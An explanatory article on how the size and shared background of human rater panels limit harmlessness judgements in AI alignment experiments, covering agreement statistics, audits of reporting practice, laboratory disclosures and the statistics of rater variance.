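# Human raters in alignment experiments: how panel size and shared background limit judgements of harmlessness

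## What does a panel of raters measure?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their designers and users intend. Much of it concerns large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a prompt. One property researchers want from such a model is harmlessness, which means that its outputs do not cause, assist or express harm. Researchers ask people to judge whether outputs are harmless because no instrument can measure this directly. These people are called raters (many papers say annotators or labellers). The raters whose judgements a study uses form its panel, and each thing they judge, usually a prompt together with the model's response, is an item. Studies define harm differently, normally in a written guideline.

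### What the judgements are for

Alignment experiments use human judgements in three ways, the best known of which is to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly raters would score any response, and then adjust the language model until its responses get higher predicted scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts safety among the method's early successes. If raters make a mistake consistently, the reward model carries it over to new prompts.

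Raters also compare finished models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports raters' judgements of eight model releases as its findings. Native speakers of American English scored responses on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", without knowing which model had produced them. Seventeen raters gave 47,408 ratings in the first phase, and twelve gave 34,848 in the second.

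A panel's remaining job is to check an automated judge, a language model that labels or scores outputs in place of people. Automated judges are cheap and can score far more text than a panel, but as Lambert notes, people still have to supply the ground truth. The check is often small. In *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for training safer models, the researchers had three crowd workers compare two responses to each of 50 sampled prompts. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the human majority in 76% of cases. The check in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) covered 50 samples from each of three test environments. Three of the paper's authors rated every sample, giving 450 ratings.

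### From a guideline to a reported rate

An invented example shows what happens to a rater's judgement before it appears in a paper. Suppose that, under the guideline, raters must mark a response harmful if it gives practical help to someone who wants to hurt a person or an animal. A user complains that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to mix into its food to make it sleep. The model names a common antihistamine and adds that the user should ask the owner first.

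Three raters judge the item. Anna thinks that drugging someone else's dog hurts it, so she marks the response harmful. Ben does not think putting the dog to sleep hurts it, so he marks the response harmless. Carla dislikes the request but gives the model credit for mentioning the owner, so she also marks the response harmless. The majority label, the one most raters chose, is "harmless".

The study has 500 items like this. On 40 of them, at least two of the three raters chose "harmful", so the paper reports a harmfulness rate of 40/500, or 8%. Anna's vote does not affect that figure. If 25 of the 40 items drew three harmful votes, 15 drew two, and another 90 items, including the dog, drew one, then 75 + 30 + 90 = 195 of the 1,500 ratings were "harmful", or 13%. Both figures are correct because the 8% is a share of items and the 13% is a share of individual ratings.

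Anna's vote could also mean several things. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of disagreement: raters misunderstand the task, the policy is unclear, or raters hold different values. They looked for these in DICES, a dataset of conversations with a chatbot in which raters had to judge only the model's response. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the model had answered safely. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, a case that the policy did not settle. Anna may likewise have judged the question instead of the answer, or found "hurt" too vague, or she may care more about animals. A majority vote treats these three cases alike, even though better instructions would correct the misreading, a clearer guideline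 would remove the vagueness, and neither would change how much she cares about animals.

### Items, ratings and people

Three numbers describe the size of such a study: the number of items (N), the number of ratings per item (K), and the number of different people in the panel (R). The invented study has N = 500 and K = 3, which gives 1,500 ratings but doesn't determine R. Anna, Ben and Carla could each have judged all 500 items, so that R = 3. This is a crossed design, in which every rater judges every item. Or 300 people could have judged five items each, so that R = 300. The paper could report "500 items, three ratings each" in both cases.

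The two panels provide different evidence, though. If Anna objects to any mention of medicines, her habit affects a third of the ratings in a panel of three, but only five out of 1,500 in a panel of 300. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, point out that treating ratings by the same person as independent overstates how much information the data hold. This often can't be corrected afterwards, because standard practice is to collect only three to five ratings per item, and many datasets don't record which ratings came from the same person.

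Datasets that keep rater identifiers show that K and R can be equal or very different. In the version of DICES that Pandita and colleagues used, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations, so K and R are both 123. A Stanford dataset of 107,620 toxic comments has 17,280 raters, but the same few people judged all 20 comments in a batch, so a reader who knew only K would think the panel was tiny.

### Agreement

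Most papers describe the quality of their ratings by agreement, or how often raters give an item the same label. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the percentage of items on which two raters match. Its weakness is that two people who labelled at random would also match on some items, and they would match more often if one label were much more common than the other.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As Artstein and Poesio set out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), the correction starts from the observed agreement Ao and the agreement Ae that chance alone would produce:

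κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. To calculate Ae, one multiplies the two raters' shares of items given each label, then adds up the products over all labels.

The table shows two invented sets of 100 items. In both, the two raters match on 90.

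| | Half the items harmful | Nearly all items safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 45 | 1 |
| Both raters say harmless | 45 | 89 |
| Only Anna says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement (Ao) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement (Ae) | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In the balanced set, each rater marks 50 items harmful, so Ae is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. In the mostly safe set, each rater marks only six items harmful, so Ae rises to 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872, and kappa falls to 0.0128/0.1128, about 0.11. If both raters had marked safe the one item they agreed was harmful, observed agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be −0.05.

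This happens in real studies of harm, where most outputs are often safe. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects reports of AI harms from social media, two raters checked samples from each stage of the process. They agreed on most items, but kappa was 0.000 in some subsets because one rater had given every item the same label. If Ben always says "harmless", the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement, so kappa must be zero.

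The low kappa is only partly an artefact. In the mostly safe set, at least one rater marked 11 items harmful, and the two agreed on just one of them. That is a poor result for a study that wants to count harmful outputs, and the 90% raw agreement hides it. But kappa would drop from 0.11 to −0.05 if both raters changed their minds about one item, so it is too unstable to rely on heavily. Some researchers switch to another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which would be about 0.89 for the same set. But AC1 uses a different model of what raters would do by chance, and *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) relays a warning from statisticians that switching to it changes the quantity measured and does not fix kappa's problems. It is safer to report the counts, or at least to put raw agreement beside the corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026)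 does.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. With two raters and two labels, it is close to kappa. Its advantage is that it also works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with graded scales, where ratings of 4 and 5 disagree less than ratings of 1 and 5. By a common convention in the social sciences, data with an alpha of 0.8 or more are considered reliable, and values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

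### What the panel is supposed to estimate

All these coefficients are based on the assumption that raters should agree, but whether they should depends on the question. "Is this response harmful?" can mean at least three things. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains the differences most clearly, though it frames them in terms of raters' roles.

The question may be whether the response breaks a written policy. Raters then apply the policy on behalf of the people who wrote it, in cases the writers have no time to read. In Coyne's terms, they extend the designers' judgement, and the designers may overrule them. The right raters have trained on the policy, and their answers match the designers' own labels on a set of cases. Agreement between raters is a sensible test here, because if Anna and Ben read the same rule and disagree about the dog, either one of them has misapplied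 it or the rule needs rewriting.

Researchers may instead want to know what a target population, such as a model's users or a country's adults, thinks of the response. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm according to their own values. Raters in such a study need no qualification, but they must be a random or representative sample of the population. Low agreement is acceptable because the study measures how opinion is divided. If a third of dog owners find the answer harmful, that proportion is the result, and reporting only the majority label would omit it. Coyne considers kappa and alpha inappropriate tests of such data. He also describes a stronger version, in which representative raters have the authority to decide how a system should behave, much like a small legislature. An unrepresentative sample would undermine their right to decide.

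The third possibility is that raters are judging a factual question, whether the response would cause harm. A vet knows whether the antihistamine would injure the dog, and a hundred dog owners may not. Expertise matters more than representativeness here, as it does for questions about explosives or drug interactions. A majority label is defensible if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong and the raters do not all make the same mistake. Even the vet can only predict the outcome, since it also depends on what the user does next.

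Researchers do not always decide which of the three they want to measure, and small changes in wording can change what they measure. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images on two questions, "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find ..." In every ethnic and gender group, the average rating was higher for the second question, by 0.14 to 0.39 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences they are told to apply or their own values, so instructions do not settle what a panel measures either.

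### Random and systematic error

A panel's result can differ from the target in two ways. The first is random error. Suppose the researchers repeat the invented study with new raters from the same pool and get harmfulness rates of 6%, 9% and 8%. The rates vary partly because of who happened to be drawn for each panel. Individual raters can also be inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Random error lowers reliability, which is how closely another panel from the same pool would repeat a result.

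Now suppose the pool consists of one laboratory's staff, who read about drugs all day and find the dog item unremarkable. Every panel drawn from it gives about 8%, while the model's users would have given 12%. This four-point difference is systematic error. Drawing another panel from the laboratory, even a larger one, would not reveal it, because adding raters from the same pool reduces only the random error. A relaxed attitude to medicines causes random error when a few members of a mixed pool have it, but systematic error when it is shared by a whole homogeneous panel, one whose members have the same background.

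Agreement cannot expose an error that everyone shares. Artstein and Poesio write that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Their shared prejudice will even raise kappa. When all three raters are authors of the paper, high agreement among them is some evidence that a fourth author would agree, but much weaker evidence that anyone else would. A result's generalisability is how far it holds for people and items outside the study, and the items matter as much as the people. The users in the DICES conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot, so even a perfect panel could not determine from those conversations how often the chatbot gives harmful answers in ordinary use.

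## How large and how varied are the panels in use?

A panel of three people from one laboratory is close to normal. The best evidence comes from two June 2026 audits of papers on natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language models.

### Three raters is the norm

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) began with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models cut these to 1,891 papers in which people judged longer generated texts, such as summaries, stories and chatbot replies. The researchers sampled 356 papers from 2024 and 2025, rejected 72 that did not qualify, and coded the other 284 by hand. Of these, 26 were about safety or jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

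Among the 77% of papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three, which was also the most common number (32%), followed by two (20%). These figures are for R, not K. The median number of items was 170, with a range from 10 to 23,040. None of the papers chose its sample size by power analysis, which estimates before a study how much data is needed to detect a difference of a given size. Fewer than 10% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for their human ratings, and 46% reported agreement between raters.

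Most papers (71%) included some information about their raters. Of these, 50% used raters described as experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors. Few gave the raters' gender (12%) or country of residence (9%), so readers often can't tell whether the raters shared a background.

Mei and colleagues counted any mention of a detail, however vague, so the real gaps are probably wider. Their own panel was also small, with five of them coding and only one coder for most papers. On a test set of five papers, they report agreement on yes/no questions as 81% (kappa 0.51) in one place and 73% (kappa 0.54) in another. Even the number of raters can be hard to extract from a paper. In the other audit, two people reading about the same study agreed on it only 73% of the time. A fair number of such mistakes would not change the median of three, though they might change the exact percentages.

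### From crowdworkers to colleagues

The other audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), is larger and more automated. It used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. It counted tasks rather than papers because one paper may use several panels, for instance crowdworkers to build a dataset and experts to check a model's answers.

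The audit's most striking result is the drop in rating by crowdworkers, whom researchers hire through online platforms. They did 47% of the tasks before 2022 and 25% from 2022 on. The share done by other named groups, such as students, experts, hired assistants and colleagues, rose from 32% to 53%, and the share done by authors rose from 7% to 11%. Because a department cannot supply hundreds of strangers as a platform can, this shift has probably made panels smaller and their members more alike, although the audit did not measure how similar the raters were.

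To check these figures, the researchers compared the model's output with labels that people had agreed on for 72 tasks. Over all categories, the model matched those labels 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. It matched only 59% of the time on where the raters came from (alpha 0.38) and 53% on their expertise (alpha 0.40). People also found these categories hard, because papers describe them vaguely. The exact shares are therefore rough, but random misreading would affect both periods and is unlikely to produce a fall of 22 points.

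The audit also found that papers reported rater training for only 18.7% of tasks and language proficiency for only 24%. They described the raters' actual expertise for a little under half of all tasks. The audit's figure for expertise is higher, at 86.5%, because it includes the 40% of tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge.

Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output documented the work less thoroughly than papers that used them to build a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that its paper reported, and evaluations scored lower throughout the period. Evaluation papers more often left out recruitment, payment, training and quality control. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that some of the unnamed raters in evaluations were the papers' own authors. If so, the 13% that Mei and colleagues found is too low.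 This matters for alignment research, which often uses panels for evaluation.

The field's main conferences introduced a checklist for authors in 2022, but it did not visibly improve reporting. Reporting had improved steadily until 2021, rose slightly in 2022 and then levelled off. Evaluations became more common in those years, but the change in the mix of tasks can't explain the levelling off, because it happened for datasets too.

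Both audits cover computational linguistics only. Much alignment research appears at machine-learning conferences, as preprints or in company reports, where practice may be better or worse. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favours papers that emphasise their human data. They warn that their reporting rates may be too high.

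### Some recent panels

The averages don't show that a panel can be varied in nationality but similar in age and training. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called AIMS to train safety classifiers, programs that flag harmful requests. Six university students wrote down what the user wanted in each of 1,275 prompts and judged whether the prompt was harmful. They judged only the prompts, not model responses. The students came from several countries in North America, Europe and Asia, but they were all about 20 to 25 years old, had a bachelor's degree and had taken courses in language processing. They did the work as coursework.

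Only 225 of the prompts had more than one rater. On these, kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced a four-point scale to "safe" or "harmful". That is moderate agreement, but they had deliberately chosen prompts that an automated classifier found hard. Each of the other 1,050 labels is one student's opinion. The researchers also divided the prompts into six bands by the classifier's estimate of how likely they were to be harmful, and gave each student one band. If one student marked more prompts harmful than another, that student may have been stricter or may have had a more harmful band, and only the prompts that several students labelled can help to separate the two explanations.

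Experienced raters don't remove this problem. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, tested Self-MOA, a method for making small language models safer without human labels. Four people with two to three years' experience of AI safety evaluation scored the responses, one rater to each. The researchers justify this by consistency and expertise, but it means that nobody can calculate agreement. They report that Self-MOA scored 7.94% higher on safety than training on a large dataset of human preferences. The average hides a split:

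| Model | Self-MOA | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 3.20 | 2.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.30 | 3.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.83 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.67 | 3.80 |
| Average | 3.50 | 3.24 |

Self-MOA did better on two models and worse on two, and without Gemma 2 the averages would be almost equal (3.60 and 3.61). Each average is based on 30 prompts. A second rater might have confirmed the large difference on Gemma 2 and shown whether the smaller differences were meaningful.

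Some panels are deliberately made up of people with a shared background. *Pluralis v0.1*, by Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), is a set of 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each combines a question with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photograph of a clock. The gift is physically harmless but taboo in Chinese-speaking cultures, because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. For a sample of model responses, three raters who knew the local language and culture judged safety and cultural appropriateness separately. They needed that shared knowledge, since a random international panel would mostly miss the problem with the clock. Variety within each country is still a concern, because three people have to represent a whole country, such as India or Pakistan. Paid vendors supplied the people who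 wrote the prompts in Singapore and India, while volunteer research teams wrote them elsewhere. If the raters came from the same sources, a difference between two countries' judgements could partly be a difference between paid workers and researchers.

A reported agreement statistic may not measure agreement between raters. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had people check 3,600 model answers for correctness. In the main text, the researchers describe these raters' judgements only as "highly consistent". The kappas they report, between 0.67 and 0.79 for six datasets, measure how consistently a model was right when the researchers reworded the instructions.

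Much larger panels exist, such as the 123 raters of DICES and the 100 of *PluriHarms*, but their purpose was to study disagreement itself.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives the best-known description of a commercial panel, the one OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to supply the judgements. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly three quarters were under 35. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A separate group, whose ratings OpenAI did not use for training, agreed on about 77%.

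OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for how closely their answers on a screening test matched its researchers' answers, including on which texts were sensitive. This makes sense if the raters are meant to apply a policy for the company, but it makes the panel less varied than its mix of nationalities suggests. Most comparisons also had only one rater, to limit costs.

Anthropic did less to standardise its raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, when guessing between two responses would give 50%. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a companion study by Ganguli and colleagues, used 324 crowdworkers in the United States,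 who tried to provoke harmful responses and rated the results. Most of the 115 who answered a demographic survey were white. The effective pool was much smaller than 324, because about 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

Later disclosures vary in detail. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the report that accompanied the models' release, Anthropic wrote that workers from data platforms help with preference judgements, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It committed to using platforms with fair pay and safe working practices. The passage does not give the number of workers, where they live or how often they agree. OpenAI gave more detail in October 2025 about its work on mental health conversations. It had drawn on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, and clinicians had reviewed more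 than 1,800 responses. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, about the same as the InstructGPT contractors, though on a different task.

Companies' research papers from 2026 also give some detail. Saha and colleagues, who work at Samsung, state their raters' years of experience, and Parrish and colleagues, whose project Google DeepMind staff co-led, say which countries used paid vendors. But each paper describes a single study, so readers learn little about who supplied the ratings behind a commercial model.

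### Why panels stay small

Cost is the obvious reason to use few human raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that labelling and adjudicating 41 papers by hand cost about €6,300 in personnel, or roughly €150 a paper. The language model processed 1,995 candidate papers for €8,300, or about €4 each.

But the time that rating takes explains the rarity of large panels better than it explains the lack of a second rater. The Self-MOA raters were told to expect two to five minutes for each of 120 items, each a prompt with several responses, so a second opinion on every item would have taken four to ten hours. The AIMS students took a median of 57 seconds per prompt. At that pace, a second label for all 1,050 prompts that had only one would have taken about 17 hours. Both are small amounts of time compared with the work of training and testing several models.

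The need for expertise narrows the choice of raters further. A study of whether a response would help someone make a weapon needs raters who know the subject, and researchers may be able to reach only a few. In the same audit, the share of tasks with highly expert raters rose from 19% before 2022 to 37% afterwards. Experts who know one another's work are also likely to share assumptions.

Harmful material can distress the people who read it, and each additional rater is another person exposed to it. The AIMS students could flag any prompt they did not want to label, using the same button as for nonsensical or repeated prompts. Mainly because of these flags, Ferrao and colleagues removed 222 of 1,946 annotations, or 11%. Raters should be able to opt out, but if they do so mostly on the worst prompts, the dataset loses the cases where harm is clearest. It may seem easier to use colleagues who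 already work on harmful content than to recruit and look after strangers.

Using colleagues as raters is also faster, since a team that tests a new version of its model every week can't recruit a new panel each time. Mei et al. accept that researchers in this position may reasonably put speed before full documentation, as long as they say so.

Habit probably explains the rest. Mei and colleagues found no consistent method for choosing a sample size in any of the papers, and a researcher who looks to earlier work will mostly find panels of two or three. Three is the smallest number of raters that always gives a majority between two labels, and two is the smallest that allows a kappa to be calculated, but neither is a reason to expect a precise result.

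### What a paper should report

Mei and colleagues list 20 details that make a human evaluation reproducible. They expect most papers to report 15 or 16, since not all 20 apply to every study. The median paper reported seven. Kunilovskaya and colleagues propose a similar minimum for every task in a paper. The table shows how often papers reported some of the main details.

| Detail | Mei and colleagues (papers) | Kunilovskaya and colleagues (tasks) |
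|---|---|---|
| Number of items (N) | 85% | 86% |
| Ratings per item (K) | – | 65% |
| Number of raters (R) | 77% | 63% |
| Where the raters came from | 35% | 90% |
| Guidelines | 52% | 34% |
| Training | – | 19% |
| Payment | 29% | 56% |
| Agreement | 46% | – |

The columns differ partly because the audits count different things. For the raters' origin, Mei and colleagues looked for a recruitment platform, and they counted any instructions as guidelines. Kunilovskaya and colleagues accepted any description of origin, such as "students", but counted guidelines only if they were complete enough to repeat the study. On payment, they also counted papers whose raters were unpaid volunteers or authors.

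Both audit teams also ask researchers to report the raters' expertise and the quality-control methods. Mei and colleagues add the reasons for choosing what to measure, how disagreements were handled, a measure of statistical uncertainty and the evaluation's limitations. When a judgement depends on social values, as many judgements of harm do, Kunilovskaya and colleagues also want relevant background, such as age, gender, nationality and political orientation. They add that researchers should not press raters for sensitive information that the study does not need. With a panel of three, even a short demographic description could identify a rater.

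These details take little space to report. Mei and colleagues fit most of theirs into one paragraph, which they offer as a template. For the invented study of 500 responses, the core of such a paragraph could read: "Three authors, all doctoral students at one university and fluent in English, each judged all 500 responses after practising on 20 others. They were unpaid. Alpha was 0.45 before discussion, and we used the majority label. The guidelines are in the appendix." A reader would then know that R and K are both three, that the raters share a workplace and a profession, and that they often disagreed.

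## How does error change as raters are added?

Whether three raters are enough depends on how divided people are about an item and on what the study reports. The simplest case is a single item labelled by majority vote among a random sample of the target population.

### The majority label on one item

If 60% of the population would call an item harmful, a majority vote of three randomly drawn raters will label it "harmless" when at least two of them come from the other 40%. The chance that all three do is 0.4³ = 0.064. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.288, because any one of the three could be the rater who calls it harmful. The total is 0.352, so the panel contradicts the majority of the population about 35% of the time. A single rater would do so 40% of the time, so adding two raters reduces the error rate by only about five percentage points.

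The table shows how often panels of other sizes give the wrong majority.

| Raters | 60% of people say harmful | 90% of people say harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 35% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 32% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 25% | 0.03% |
| 21 | 17% | under 0.01% |
| 101 | 2% | under 0.01% |

Three raters do well when nearly everyone agrees, though small error rates can still add up. Suppose that for each of 400 of the 500 items in the invented study, only 10% of people would call the item harmful. Random panels of three would label about 11 of these 400 items harmful (400 × 0.028). The study reported 40 harmful items, so more than a quarter of them could be items that 90% of people consider harmless.

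The improvement with size is an instance of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. In the example, a rater is "right" when they agree with most of the population. Real panels often violate the independence assumption.

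### The reliability of an average

Many studies average each item's ratings instead of taking a majority. Each rating equals the item's average score in the pool of raters plus the rater's deviation from that average. If the item averages have a variance of 0.3 and the deviations a variance of 0.7, the reliability of a single rater is the item averages' share of the total variance, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3. This is also the correlation between two raters' scores across items. Averaging three raters divides the variance of the deviations by three and leaves the variance of the item averages unchanged, so reliability rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.233) = 0.56.

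The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910. If ρ(1) is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of K raters is

ρ(K) = K × ρ(1) / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ(1))

The value is 0.3 for one rater, 0.81 for ten and 0.90 for twenty. The first nine additional raters add 0.51, but the next ten add only 0.09.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people scored how similar 353 pairs of words were. Reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of all 13. They then collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair. Between the rounds, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for the averages. The formula closely predicted this rise from only two ratings per pair.

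Low agreement between individuals is therefore compatible with a very repeatable average. If single raters had a reliability of only 0.1, the average of 123 raters, the number who rated DICES, would still have a reliability of 0.93. Wong and Paritosh argue that papers which use averages but report only agreement between individuals understate the reliability of their data. But averaging over a large panel can produce high reliability even when the guideline is bad, which hides the problem. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, because single-rater reliability describes the labelling process and the reliability of the K-rater average describes the data that researchers use.

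The formula applies only to averages. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes on yes/no labels, the most common kind of harm data. Researchers can still measure the reliability of majority labels directly by having two panels label the same items and calculating alpha between the two sets of majority labels.

Reliability in this sense also concerns how items compare with one another. If Anna is stricter than Ben on every item, they may still rank the items identically, but her strictness changes the overall harmfulness rate. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) distinguishes relative from absolute error in a study where language models did the rating. Relative error includes only the effects that change how one person's score compares with another's, whereas absolute error also includes the effects that shift everyone's score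 equally. A safety paper that reports "8% of responses were harmful" needs the absolute error because it is claiming an overall rate.

### Where the error in an overall rate comes from

Suppose that three raters each judge the same 500 responses to some difficult prompts, scoring 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and that the mean score is 0.40. The variance of a single score is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Imagine that it divides as follows:

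- 0.06 comes from the items, because some responses are more harmful than others.
- 0.03 comes from the raters, because some are stricter than others. The square root of 0.03 is about 0.17, so a typical rater's personal rate is some 17 points above or below the average.
- 0.15 is residual, meaning everything that is left over.

The residual includes carelessness, but also reactions that a particular rater has to a particular item, such as Anna's to drugging a dog. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) cites a study in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 26% of the variance, differences between judges for 15%, and individual judges' tastes for individual faces for 33%. The remaining 26% was error. The proportions may differ for judgements of harm, and a study that collects only one rating per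 rater and item can't separate taste from error.

To find the error in the mean score, average each part separately. There are N item effects, R rater effects and N × R residuals, and the parts are independent, so their variances add:

variance of the mean = item variance/N + rater variance/R + residual variance/(N × R)

With 500 items and three raters, the variance is 0.06/500 + 0.03/3 + 0.15/1,500 = 0.00012 + 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.01022. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.10. Almost all of the variance comes from the raters' term, 0.03/3, which adding items does not reduce.

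| Design | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, all judging 500 items | 1,500 | 0.101 |
| 3 raters, all judging 5,000 items | 15,000 | 0.100 |
| 30 raters, all judging 500 items | 15,000 | 0.034 |
| 30 raters, judging 50 of 500 items each | 1,500 | 0.035 |
| 300 raters, judging 5 of 500 items each | 1,500 | 0.018 |

Using ten times as many raters cuts the error by two thirds, while using ten times as many items barely changes it. The fourth design achieves nearly the same reduction with no more ratings than the first, because each of the 30 raters judges 50 items instead of 500. Recruitment and training cost more, and comparisons between items become noisier because some items may happen to get stricter raters than others. The fourth design is still usually a good choice for estimating an overall rate.

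The standard error of 0.10 also assumes that the researchers know how much raters vary, but in practice they would have to estimate this from the same three raters. A 95% confidence interval normally extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean, but with three raters the multiplier is about 4.3. The interval around 0.40 would then run from zero to above 0.80.

### Raters as a random factor

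Researchers can easily miss this error. If they treat the 1,500 scores as independent, they will calculate a standard error of √(0.24/1,500) = 0.013, about an eighth of the correct value. Averaging the three scores for each item and measuring how the 500 averages vary gives √((0.06 + 0.15/3)/500) = 0.015. This is hardly better, because Anna's strictness raises every item's average equally and so does not affect the differences between items.

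The figure of 0.015 measures only how much the rate would change if the same three people judged 500 other responses. Statisticians call a factor fixed if a study's conclusions apply only to the cases studied, and random if those cases are a sample from a larger set. This calculation treats the raters as fixed.

The psychologist Herbert Clark raised the same problem in 1973 about language experiments. Researchers generalised their results to new participants but treated the words they had chosen as if they were the whole language. Wolsiefer explains that results from such an analysis carry over to new participants only if researchers use exactly the same stimuli again. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny note that researchers seldom account for the sampling of stimuli, despite many warnings. In their 2017 review, they write that this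 has led to far too many false positives and, probably, many failed replications.

Psychologists usually have many participants and few stimuli, whereas the alignment papers that Mei and colleagues coded had a median of three raters and 170 items. The same mathematics applies in both cases. Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model, a regression that estimates the variance between participants and between stimuli together. It requires a record of who gave each rating, and with three raters its estimate of the variance between raters will be very rough.

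Treating raters as fixed is right when they are the entire population of interest, as when a company's three policy writers are the final authority on what their policy means. When a paper reports that a model is harmful 40% of the time, the claim usually extends beyond the raters who took part.

### Comparing two models

A small panel causes less error when comparing two models than when scoring one, provided the same people judge both. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each judge an old model and a new one on the same prompts, with thousands of responses from each model, so that chance has little effect on each person's percentages.

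| Rater | Old model, harmful | New model, harmful | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| Ben | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| Carla | 30% | 35% | +5 |

Anna is 30 points stricter than Ben on both models, yet they find the same improvement. Her strictness affects both of her percentages equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The danger of the prompts also cancels, because both models received the same ones. If a separate panel of three had judged each model, strictness would not cancel. With a rater variance of 0.03, strictness alone would give the measured improvement a standard error of √(0.03/3 + 0.03/3) = 0.14, or 14 points.

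Carla's reaction does not cancel out, because she responds to the change of model differently from the other raters. She finds the new model more harmful because it refuses more often, and she thinks a curt refusal can hurt someone in distress. Only a larger sample of raters can show how common such a response is. The average change is −5 points, but the three raters' changes have a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so the standard error is 8.7/√3 = 5 points, as large as the improvement itself. Having the same three raters read more responses would not help, but thirty raters who varied as much would bring the standard error down to 1.6 points.

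In the terms that Judd and colleagues use, the raters' intercepts (their general levels) cancel and their slopes (their reactions to the change) remain. The variance of the difference has the same form as before:

variance of the difference = variance of item changes/N + variance of rater changes/R + residual variance of changes/(N × R)

Their own formulas look slightly different because they code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so a slope is half the difference between conditions and a factor of 2 appears in the standard error.

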